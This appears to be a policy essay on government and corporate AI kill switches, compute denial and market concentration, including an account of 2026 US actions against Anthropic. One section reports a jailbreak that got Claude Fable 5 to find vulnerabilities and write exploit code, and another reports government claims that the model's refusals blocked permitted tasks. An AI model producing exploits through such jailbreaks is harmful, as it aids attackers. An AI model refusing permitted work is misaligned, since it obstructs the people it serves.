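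### Giving the switch to companies, or to nobody

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to install a shutdown mechanism but let them decide when to use it, so the government would not choose which systems to shut down. In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, blocking it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said Congress should first understand the technology better, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions.

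No official could use Kennedy's switch against a chosen company, but the company itself might not use it either. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" for using one, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. A developer that stopped its model because it suspected a problem would lose customers to competitors that waited.

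Bill Gates objects to the whole discussion. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that makes them impossible to shut down, and reports that he would rather require monitoring. Vermeer agrees that stopping a model locally is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. But this mainly shows that companies can stop their models, and leaves open who should be able to force them to do so.

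Lieu argues that without a statute, the government has to improvise. He writes that in June it had to use "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is a good argument, and it also applies to selective use. The AI Kill Switch Act at least requires an incident, a proportionate response and a report, while officials using a law meant for something else may face none of these requirements. The gaps in the bill are a reason to amend it, but less clearly a reason to have no such law.

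### Halting everyone

A general halt avoids the choice between companies, at least in principle. Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes a regime in which governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute. They would also move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Developers could keep running existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. The regime is mutual because no major power would hold back for long unless it could check that its rivals were too.

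Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to impose such a halt without noticing. Chips are spreading to more countries, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hidden cluster with a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous model today would be large enough in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. The leading open models are only about a terabyte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A government without a switch might consider far more extreme measures. Barnett mentions a RAND study of electromagnetic pulses and of shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

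People who expect AI to become this dangerous think having no off-switch is clearly worse than having one that somebody might abuse. They can also argue that a halt may prevent a monopoly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, lists concentration of power among the dangers that a coordinated halt could help governments avoid.

However, a government could use the same equipment selectively. Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI development needs largely the same infrastructure as halting it, and recommends chips that must prove their location to work. Once these chips exist, a government could spare one developer by changing its policy, without installing anything new.

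A general halt can have exemptions too. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres, and might stockpile chips before a halt begins. This is the defence exemption on a larger scale, and it could leave a military project as the only one still training. The United States and China each have a strong reason to insist on inspecting the other. A private company has no comparable way to demand inspections of its own government's data centres, so mutual suspicion protects it much less.

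The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further in some ways than the regime Barnett describes. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. A permanent ban gives officials less room for favouritism than an emergency order, because nobody is waiting for permission to resume the banned work. But the department would still have to decide which systems were too close to the limit, and developers of permitted systems would compete under its supervision.

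### Rules against selective use

Lawmakers could write rules aimed directly at selectivity. Each would make a shutdown fairer and, in some emergencies, less useful.

The simplest rule is that whoever orders a shutdown must stop their own machines as well. For a government, this should include any developer that it owns, funds or relies on. Otherwise it could spare a favoured developer by using it as a contractor rather than owning it. The rule removes most of the gain from switching off a rival, but it could leave a country without its best cyber defences during an attack. It also makes officials slower to act, and Vermeer already thinks that people have too little reason to use a switch. A limited exception, like the one for small gold mines, would reduce these drawbacks. The favoured developer could keep running the copies that defenders need, but could not train new models or take new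 customers. Inspectors would then have to verify what it was running, perhaps on classified systems.

Orders could also expire after, say, 14 days unless renewed. This helps only if another institution, such as a court or Congress, must approve each renewal. The national emergencies behind American sanctions lapse after a year, but presidents can renew them alone and routinely do. But if approval were required, a dangerous model could come back online when an order expired because Congress was in recess or a judge had not finished reading secret evidence. Longer periods reduce that risk but give a favoured developer more time to pull ahead.

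Restarting every company on the same day would prevent an official from helping one by moving it up the queue. In the example with a single inspection team, all three developers would wait nine weeks. The first would lose six weeks of business after inspectors had cleared it, and its customers, which might include hospitals, would lose six weeks of service. A company with plenty of cash could prolong its own inspection to keep a weaker competitor closed. A better version might let each company serve its existing customers once it passes, but delay new sales and training runs until all have passed or a deadline arrives. That would be more complicated to enforce, and the deadline would have to allow for a company that was unsafe.

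Competitors should have no say in a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult two other officials, but does not prohibit taking advice from a rival developer, or from a cloud company that sells its own models. A rule could exclude anyone with a financial interest in the outcome, including officials who own shares. But the people best able to recognise a model from traces of an attack probably work for its competitors, and excluding them could lengthen the blackout or lead investigators to the wrong company. Those employees could instead give technical evidence in writing, without recommending whom to stop, and the target could answer it. Public logs of orders and refusals would help outsiders see whether that evidence kept favouring the same developer, though during an attack the attacker might also learn from them what investigators had found.

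The last rule concerns what happens when nobody acts. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This would stop chips much faster than licences lasting days, but a broken network could close every data centre at once, and an official could stop one company by doing nothing. If chips kept working until someone ordered them to stop, shutting down a company would require a deliberate act that a court could examine. The appeals procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act could change in the same way, so that an order would lapse if the Secretary failed to answer a petition within five days.

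This default would also make it useful to require several signatures. If a licence needs six of nine signatures, any four signatories can shut the hardware down by refusing to sign. If a shutdown needed six signatures instead, those four could prevent one but could not cause it.

A related idea is "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a protected processor on the chip would check each job against rules stored there. Such a chip could keep working without fresh permission as long as its jobs complied with the rules, and its designers could require several parties to approve any change to them. An authority that wanted to exclude one company would then have to write a rule excluding that company and persuade the other parties to approve it.

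A default that favours the owner works worst for smuggled chips, because an order to stop or a change of rules may never reach them. An overworked department could also release a dangerous model by missing a five-day deadline. A government could reduce the smuggling problem by using expiring licences only for exported chips and letting registered chips at home run until someone stops them. That would protect domestic developers from a quiet refusal to renew their licences, but foreign owners would still depend on the exporting government's permission.

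## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, US officials twice acted against Anthropic, a leading AI developer, without a kill-switch law and while its rivals kept operating. In February and March, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from military work as a "supply chain risk". In June, the Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models so tightly that it took them offline worldwide. Neither action disabled any hardware, but together they are the best recent evidence of how fast officials can move against a single AI company and how little they may have to explain.

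### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping people attack computer systems. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that look for and fix software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

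On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's call.

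A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a trade measure could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

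The government used a power that applied only to foreigners, and on paper Americans could still use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. If developers build them, a similar order would cut off fewer people. Such an order would also work less well against a training cluster, because an employer knows its engineers' nationalities and could let the Americans keep working.

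The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was therefore a recall, and Anthropic could still use its compute. But the order interfered with research because many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the new models for their work.

### Was there a good reason to stop these models?

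Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, older Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

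Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed with the result. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. The news outlet Semafor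 reported a further reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic showed that the information Fable gave Amazon was easy to get elsewhere. Officials were worried about what else the model could do, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If one jailbreak works, a more serious one may follow. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. That is a respectable reason for stopping one company and not the others. But nobody has published a jailbreak of Fable that reached those stronger abilities, and the government gave no details of its concern in the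 letter. A user's jailbreak might not count as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

A rule that stops only the most capable model restricts whichever developer is ahead. It would therefore be much more useful to a government whose favoured developer is second than to one whose favourite already leads, since it would restrict that favourite.

Amazon's role is awkward because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but also builds competing AI models. As an investor, it had good reason to protect Anthropic, and no evidence has emerged that it wanted to help its own models. Its researchers were also the ones who found the problem. Still, Amazon made the call that led to Anthropic's best model going offline, and it has declined to discuss what it told the government.

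### How the order ended

Anthropic complied and negotiated. It trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

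Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to important new models, assign technical staff to help test them, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order. Even so, officials had only ordered a stop, yet they ended up with a little of what a takeover might have given them, including use of some of the company's compute.

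### OpenAI's restricted launch

In June the government also restricted OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, which suggests that officials were not trying to help OpenAI by removing a rival. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI launched the model the next day for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

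The White House later cleared a general release, which OpenAI planned for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). By then, Fable 5 had been back on sale for eight days. This is strong evidence against the idea that the administration was simply using its powers to help OpenAI beat Anthropic.

The government treated the two companies differently, though. Its order to Anthropic took away a model people were already using, while OpenAI received a request before launch and describes its own restrictions as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). A delayed launch does less damage than a recall because customers have not yet built businesses that depend on the model.

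OpenAI may also have cooperated partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and that companies would now avoid antagonising the White House. On this view, using the power once was enough to make the next company more willing to agree. But the request may have had other causes. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June directing agencies to set up a voluntary system for early government access to powerful models, and OpenAI had already been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month.

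For a few days at the end of June, the government chose who could use both companies' newest models. It had approved some American organisations for Mythos 5 and about 20 companies for GPT-5.6. Choosing users in this way may be easier to abuse than sparing one developer, because an official could give a favoured bank, arms manufacturer or AI company a head start without stopping any developer from training models.

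### The Pentagon contract and two threats

The earlier dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's contract terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

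Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official handling the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A military customer could reasonably refuse to work that way. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and nobody disputes that it was free to switch.

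On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. that Friday. The second option would cut the company off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case, noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

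The two actions also required very different amounts of cooperation from Anthropic. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described the use of the Act as forcing Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. That would take engineers who know how Anthropic trains Claude. Hegseth could exclude the company with some paperwork and have his own staff remove the software.

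Officials chose to exclude Anthropic, but this did not get the Pentagon Claude on the terms it wanted. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, the restricted model that Anthropic had announced that month. Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions to keep the military's business, but when it lost its best product in June, it made changes to it within 18 days. The issues were different, and a software filter is easier to concede than a principle, but a developer probably finds it much harder to hold out when an order cuts it off from all its customers.

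### "Any commercial activity"

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

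Read literally, that sentence ordered compute denial. Anthropic rents servers from cloud companies and depends on chips that others design. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and NVIDIA's chips are in military computers. Renting out a server, selling a chip and servicing a machine are all commercial activities, so each of these companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute. Lawyers call this kind of pressure on third parties a secondary boycott. The statement is probably the closest an American official has publicly come to ordering selective denial against a frontier developer.

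At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. Lin asked whether the sentence was false. Hamilton agreed that it "didn't reflect the immediate intent" of the department, Law & Crime reported, and said the government did not plan to drop contractors for using Anthropic in unrelated work.

By then the post had been up for 25 days and had done some damage. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected the full set of restrictions to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in force.

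Anthropic's main suppliers seem to have stayed. In June, Amazon was still providing much of its computing, and all three cloud companies were selling its models. They may have been reluctant to lose a huge customer, and their lawyers could see that the procurement law Hegseth relied on did not support the ban. The post therefore seems to have worked best on customers, who could easily switch models. This is reassuring, because using intimidation to deny a company compute depends on its suppliers giving in. The suppliers might have behaved differently if the Pentagon had written the ban into their contracts.

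### Two laws and two courts

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower than the post. It kept Anthropic out of the government's own supply chain and rested on two laws.

The first, section 3252 of the military code, came from a 2010 effort to protect sensitive military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary can exclude a supplier from those systems after consulting officials, deciding in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notifying Congress. It does not let the secretary tell contractors to stop unrelated business with the supplier.

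The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government buys. Because of this risk, an agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and can bar its contractors from using that supplier in the agency's work. The agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but it can delay both for urgent national security reasons. Challenges under this Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

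Anthropic won its challenge to the first action. It sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and broken the procurement law. She treated Hegseth's ban on commercial activity as an official act that exceeded his authority, even though the government had disowned it.

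The government's thin justification consisted of a four-page memo by Michael, written after both social media posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, was based largely on what the company had said to the press.

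On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

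The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws, since a company more easily counts as "any person" than as "an adversary". The majority decided that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions, so what mattered was what Anthropic does, "not *why*" it does it. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling could let the government use a defence against foreign spies to coerce ordinary contractors.

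The association speaks for companies that sell to the government, but its worry is reasonable. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If refusals can make a supplier a risk regardless of motive, a defence secretary could probably find grounds against several developers and choose which to act against. The ruling leaves a stronger defence to a developer that accepts the term Anthropic refused, which the department considered essential. The 2018 Act also covers only government purchases, so it would not let Hegseth forbid Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic for commercial work.

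On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected on 20 November that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, had earlier filed a brief supporting Anthropic, evidently thinking the precedent mattered more than the business their employers might gain.

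### What a hardware shutdown would have changed

An off-switch in Anthropic's chips would have saved the government very little time in June, because the company obeyed the written order in under five hours. It did so despite disagreeing with the order, and after attempts at persuasion had failed earlier that day.

The effect on Anthropic would have been far greater. Its older models would have stopped running along with the new ones, and it would have lost its income. It would also have struggled to meet the government's condition for lifting the order, because it needed working chips to train the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique and to run the tests showing that other models could do the same. A government that switches off a developer's hardware until the developer fixes its model may make the fix impossible, unless it leaves enough compute running for repairs.

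Delay would also have mattered more if the February post had really cut off Anthropic's compute. At the growth rate Ansari reports, the compute behind frontier models grows by about 11% in the 27 days it took to win the first injunction, and a developer could recover from that. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic asked for emergency relief on 11 March and lost on 25 September, and frontier compute doubles in that time. How far a stopped developer fell behind could therefore depend on which law an official cited in the order, because that determines which court hears the case.

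Neither action came close to producing a monopoly. In July, Anthropic's public model was back on sale, the White House had cleared OpenAI's, and officials had given no sign of wanting only one developer to survive. The cases make the second premise more plausible, because officials twice acted against one company within days and gave reasons that were hard to test at the time. They offer less support for the first premise, because the officials were withdrawing a product and ending contracts. When Hegseth went further in a post and threatened the company's compute, the government's lawyer told a judge that the post had no legal effect.

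## Whether switching off rivals leaves one holder of frontier capability

Suppose the five developers in the opening example have 100 units of compute between them. The favoured developer has 20, and the others have 30, 25, 15 and 10. When the others stop, its share of running compute rises from 20% to 100%, but it still has only 20 units. Seizing their machines would also raise its share to 100%, and would give it all 100 units.

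### Share and amount

The share matters most when a developer only has to do better than someone else. An intruder gets in by finding a software flaw before the defenders fix it, so slowing the defenders' AI can help as much as speeding up the intruder's own. Similarly, in bargaining, a hospital that can buy frontier AI from only one company has to accept that company's terms, even if the company is small.

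The amount of hardware matters for large jobs. A training run that would take three months on 100 units takes at least 15 months on 20. The favoured developer therefore cannot train a bigger model after the shutdown than it could the day before, whereas a developer that had seized its rivals' machines could start training one almost at once.

Serving customers also takes hardware, so a developer that suddenly inherited the customers of four competitors would run short of computing capacity. This happened to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026, after it unveiled Kimi K3, a model it said came close to Anthropic's Fable. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the unveiling because demand had overwhelmed its capacity.

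For some tasks, neither the share nor the amount matters much beyond a certain point. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if the measures of performance people care about have an upper limit, more developers can operate at the frontier in the long run. Translating routine letters may be such a task, and a developer with only a few chips left after a shutdown could do it as well as anyone. Finding software flaws before an opponent does probably has no such limit.

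### How much reach a monopoly needs

A real shutdown would miss some chips. If *a* is the holder's compute, *r* is its rivals' combined compute and *q* is the reach, then:

share = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

If the shutdown reaches 90% of the rivals' hardware, they keep 8 of their 80 units of compute, and the holder has 20 of the remaining 28, or 71%. The strongest rival falls from 30 units to 3, so the holder goes from having two-thirds as much compute as this rival to having 6.7 times as much.

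| Reach | Holder's share | Holder's compute relative to strongest rival | Concentration index | Holder's share if it starts with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.67 | 2,250 | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 1.3 | 2,400 | 10% |
| 75% | 50% | 2.7 | 3,220 | 17% |
| 90% | 71% | 6.7 | 5,340 | 34% |
| 97% | 89% | 22 | 8,010 | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | no rival left | 10,000 | 100% |

The last few percentage points of rivals' compute matter most. A holder that starts with 20% of all compute adds only 13 points to its share by stopping half of its rivals' compute, but going from stopping 90% to stopping 97% adds 18. To get a 90% share, that holder needs to stop about 97% of its rivals' compute, and one that starts with 5% needs to stop 99.4%.

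The concentration index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how close a market is to a monopoly. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Five equal companies score 2,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the market of five developers was already highly concentrated before the shutdown. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. That number falls from 4.4 to 1.9 at a reach of 90%, which is closer to two equal companies than to a monopoly.

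The formula and the index can both mislead if the shutdown affects rivals unevenly. Suppose the 8 surviving units all belong to the strongest rival. The holder's share is still 71%, but it has only 2.5 times as much compute as that rival. The index rises to about 5,920, which would normally mean less competition, even though the holder now faces a stronger competitor. If the shutdown stops three rivals completely but misses the 30-unit developer, the holder only moves from third place to second.

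### Who uses AI compute, and who owns it

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Their shares of the total are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which give a concentration index of about 2,220. The worked example is therefore close to the real distribution, though the estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

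But these five developers use less than a third of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total is therefore about 20 million, of which the five developers use about 6 million. If someone stopped all of them except Anthropic, Anthropic's share of the compute used by leading developers would rise from 19% to 100%, but its share of the world's running compute would rise only from about 6% to 8%.

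The stopped developers could try to move onto the other 14 million. Companies use much of this compute to select advertisements and videos or to serve ordinary cloud customers. Google owns over three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, so it could reassign some chips from its other businesses if an order stopped only DeepMind's clusters. Meta could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and would have to outbid other cloud customers. To keep any of these developers stopped, an order would have to bind the company and its suppliers rather than list particular chips.

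### Who could get that much reach

The US government is the strongest candidate. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Orders to these five companies could therefore cover most of it. Many of the remaining owners are smaller American cloud companies that the government could also order to stop.

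Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100 equivalents. If the US government somehow stopped everyone except Anthropic and these Chinese owners, its reach would cover about 95% of the world's compute, but Anthropic would have only 54% of the compute still running. Chinese companies do not pool their chips, so the largest Chinese developer would be much weaker than their combined share suggests, but it would still be a competitor.

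Such a broad shutdown would also be very destructive, because it would switch off search features, shopping recommendations and the cloud services of thousands of companies that do not build AI models. A government would more plausibly forbid particular developers to use compute anywhere. That would do less damage, but officials would have to check what the remaining data centres were running, and some data centre owners might want to help the banned developers.

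A chip designer's power to switch off rivals is smaller than its market share suggests. NVIDIA dominates the market, but Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents. If DeepMind uses the same mix of chips as its parent company, an NVIDIA off-switch would leave it with about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than all the compute Anthropic uses. NVIDIA could badly hurt a developer that depends on its chips, but it could not eliminate all of an ally's competitors.

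A cloud company can cut off only the rivals that rent from it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic mainly uses Amazon and Google. Even if Google supplied all of Anthropic's compute and redirected it to DeepMind, DeepMind would have 45% of the five developers' compute and OpenAI would still have 28%. The developers also depend on one another's owners, so a company that cut off a competitor might put its own supply at risk. For example, SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and Meta has signed cloud deals with Google.

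A laboratory acting alone can do little to switch off its rivals' chips. It has no authority over them, and usually rents its own. It would have to persuade a government, make a deal with several suppliers, or attack its rivals' computers. Lobbying seems much more plausible than a cyberattack that disables 97% of four competitors' chips and keeps them off.

More customers depend on companies further up the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain bottlenecks, measured concentration at every stage of AI production and found that it increases towards the raw materials. A country that refines nearly all of some mineral could affect every chipmaker at once. But it could only cut off future supplies, so the chips already in data centres would keep running.

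### Raising rivals' costs

Excluding competitors can be profitable even if it does not produce a monopoly. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a dominant company can harm its rivals. It can sell below cost until they go out of business, losing money now in the hope of earning it back later, or it can make their supplies more expensive. A rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, which lets the dominant company raise its price or take more customers right away. The rival does not have to leave the market, and the dominant company does not need larger financial reserves than its rival.

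In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. Suppose a new safety rule adds $10 to the rivals' cost of completing a task with AI and $1 to the dominant company's. If the market price rises by $4, the dominant company earns $3 more on every task it was already selling. The price rises less if customers can easily do without the product.

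A selective shutdown is an extreme version of this strategy, since it makes rivals' costs prohibitive and costs the favoured developer almost nothing. This helps explain why a developer might welcome a shutdown with a reach of only 75%, even though it would still face serious competition. With only 20 units of compute, however, the developer could not serve most of its rivals' customers, so it would profit mainly by charging more. A developer that had seized the other 80 units could also sell more.

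Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a two-step test for deciding when exclusion harms competition. A court should first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises rivals' costs, which depends on whether the rivals can find other suppliers or substitutes. If it does, the court should ask whether this lets the excluding company raise its price above the competitive level, which depends on whether customers can turn to a seller the company failed to exclude.

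A cloud suspension probably satisfies the first step while AI chips are scarce. The second step is harder, because the stopped developers' customers could turn to Chinese models or older ones. Liebeler, in a critical reply to Krattenmaker and Salop, noted that courts had come to require proof of injury to competition in the market rather than just to a competitor. Four idle AI companies could easily prove their own injury, but they would also have to show that their customers lacked good alternatives.

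The closest historical parallel to compute denial involves electricity. According to Krattenmaker and Salop's *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly paid several power companies in 1914 not to supply rival producers. Alcoa took no electricity from these companies. Krattenmaker and Salop call such an agreement a "naked" exclusionary right, because the buyer gets nothing from it except its competitors' exclusion.

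Switching off rivals' chips differs from an ordinary exclusive contract. If a developer rents all of one cloud company's chips, its rivals lose that supplier, but the developer may also give up chips it was renting elsewhere, which its rivals can then rent. The price of compute might not change at all. When someone switches chips off, no others become available. The stopped developers all look for replacements at the same time, which makes the remaining compute more expensive for everybody, including hospitals and universities that had no part in the dispute.

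Under the essential facilities doctrine, American courts have sometimes punished a company for refusing competitors something they cannot do without. In 1983, a court held AT&T liable for denying MCI, a new long-distance telephone company, equal access to its local networks. A developer that lost its cloud account might make a similar argument about compute, but in a 2004 case about another telephone company, the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine.

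Competition law offers even less protection if the government excludes the rivals. Krattenmaker and Salop cite a 1961 case in which truckers accused the railways of trying to raise the truckers' costs by influencing state legislation. The Supreme Court ruled for the railways, because competition law does not generally forbid companies to ask the government for laws that hurt their competitors. A developer that persuaded officials to shut down its rivals could probably use the same defence, unless its campaign was a sham. It would face more legal risk if it paid a cloud company to shut them down.

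### Chips that an American order cannot reach

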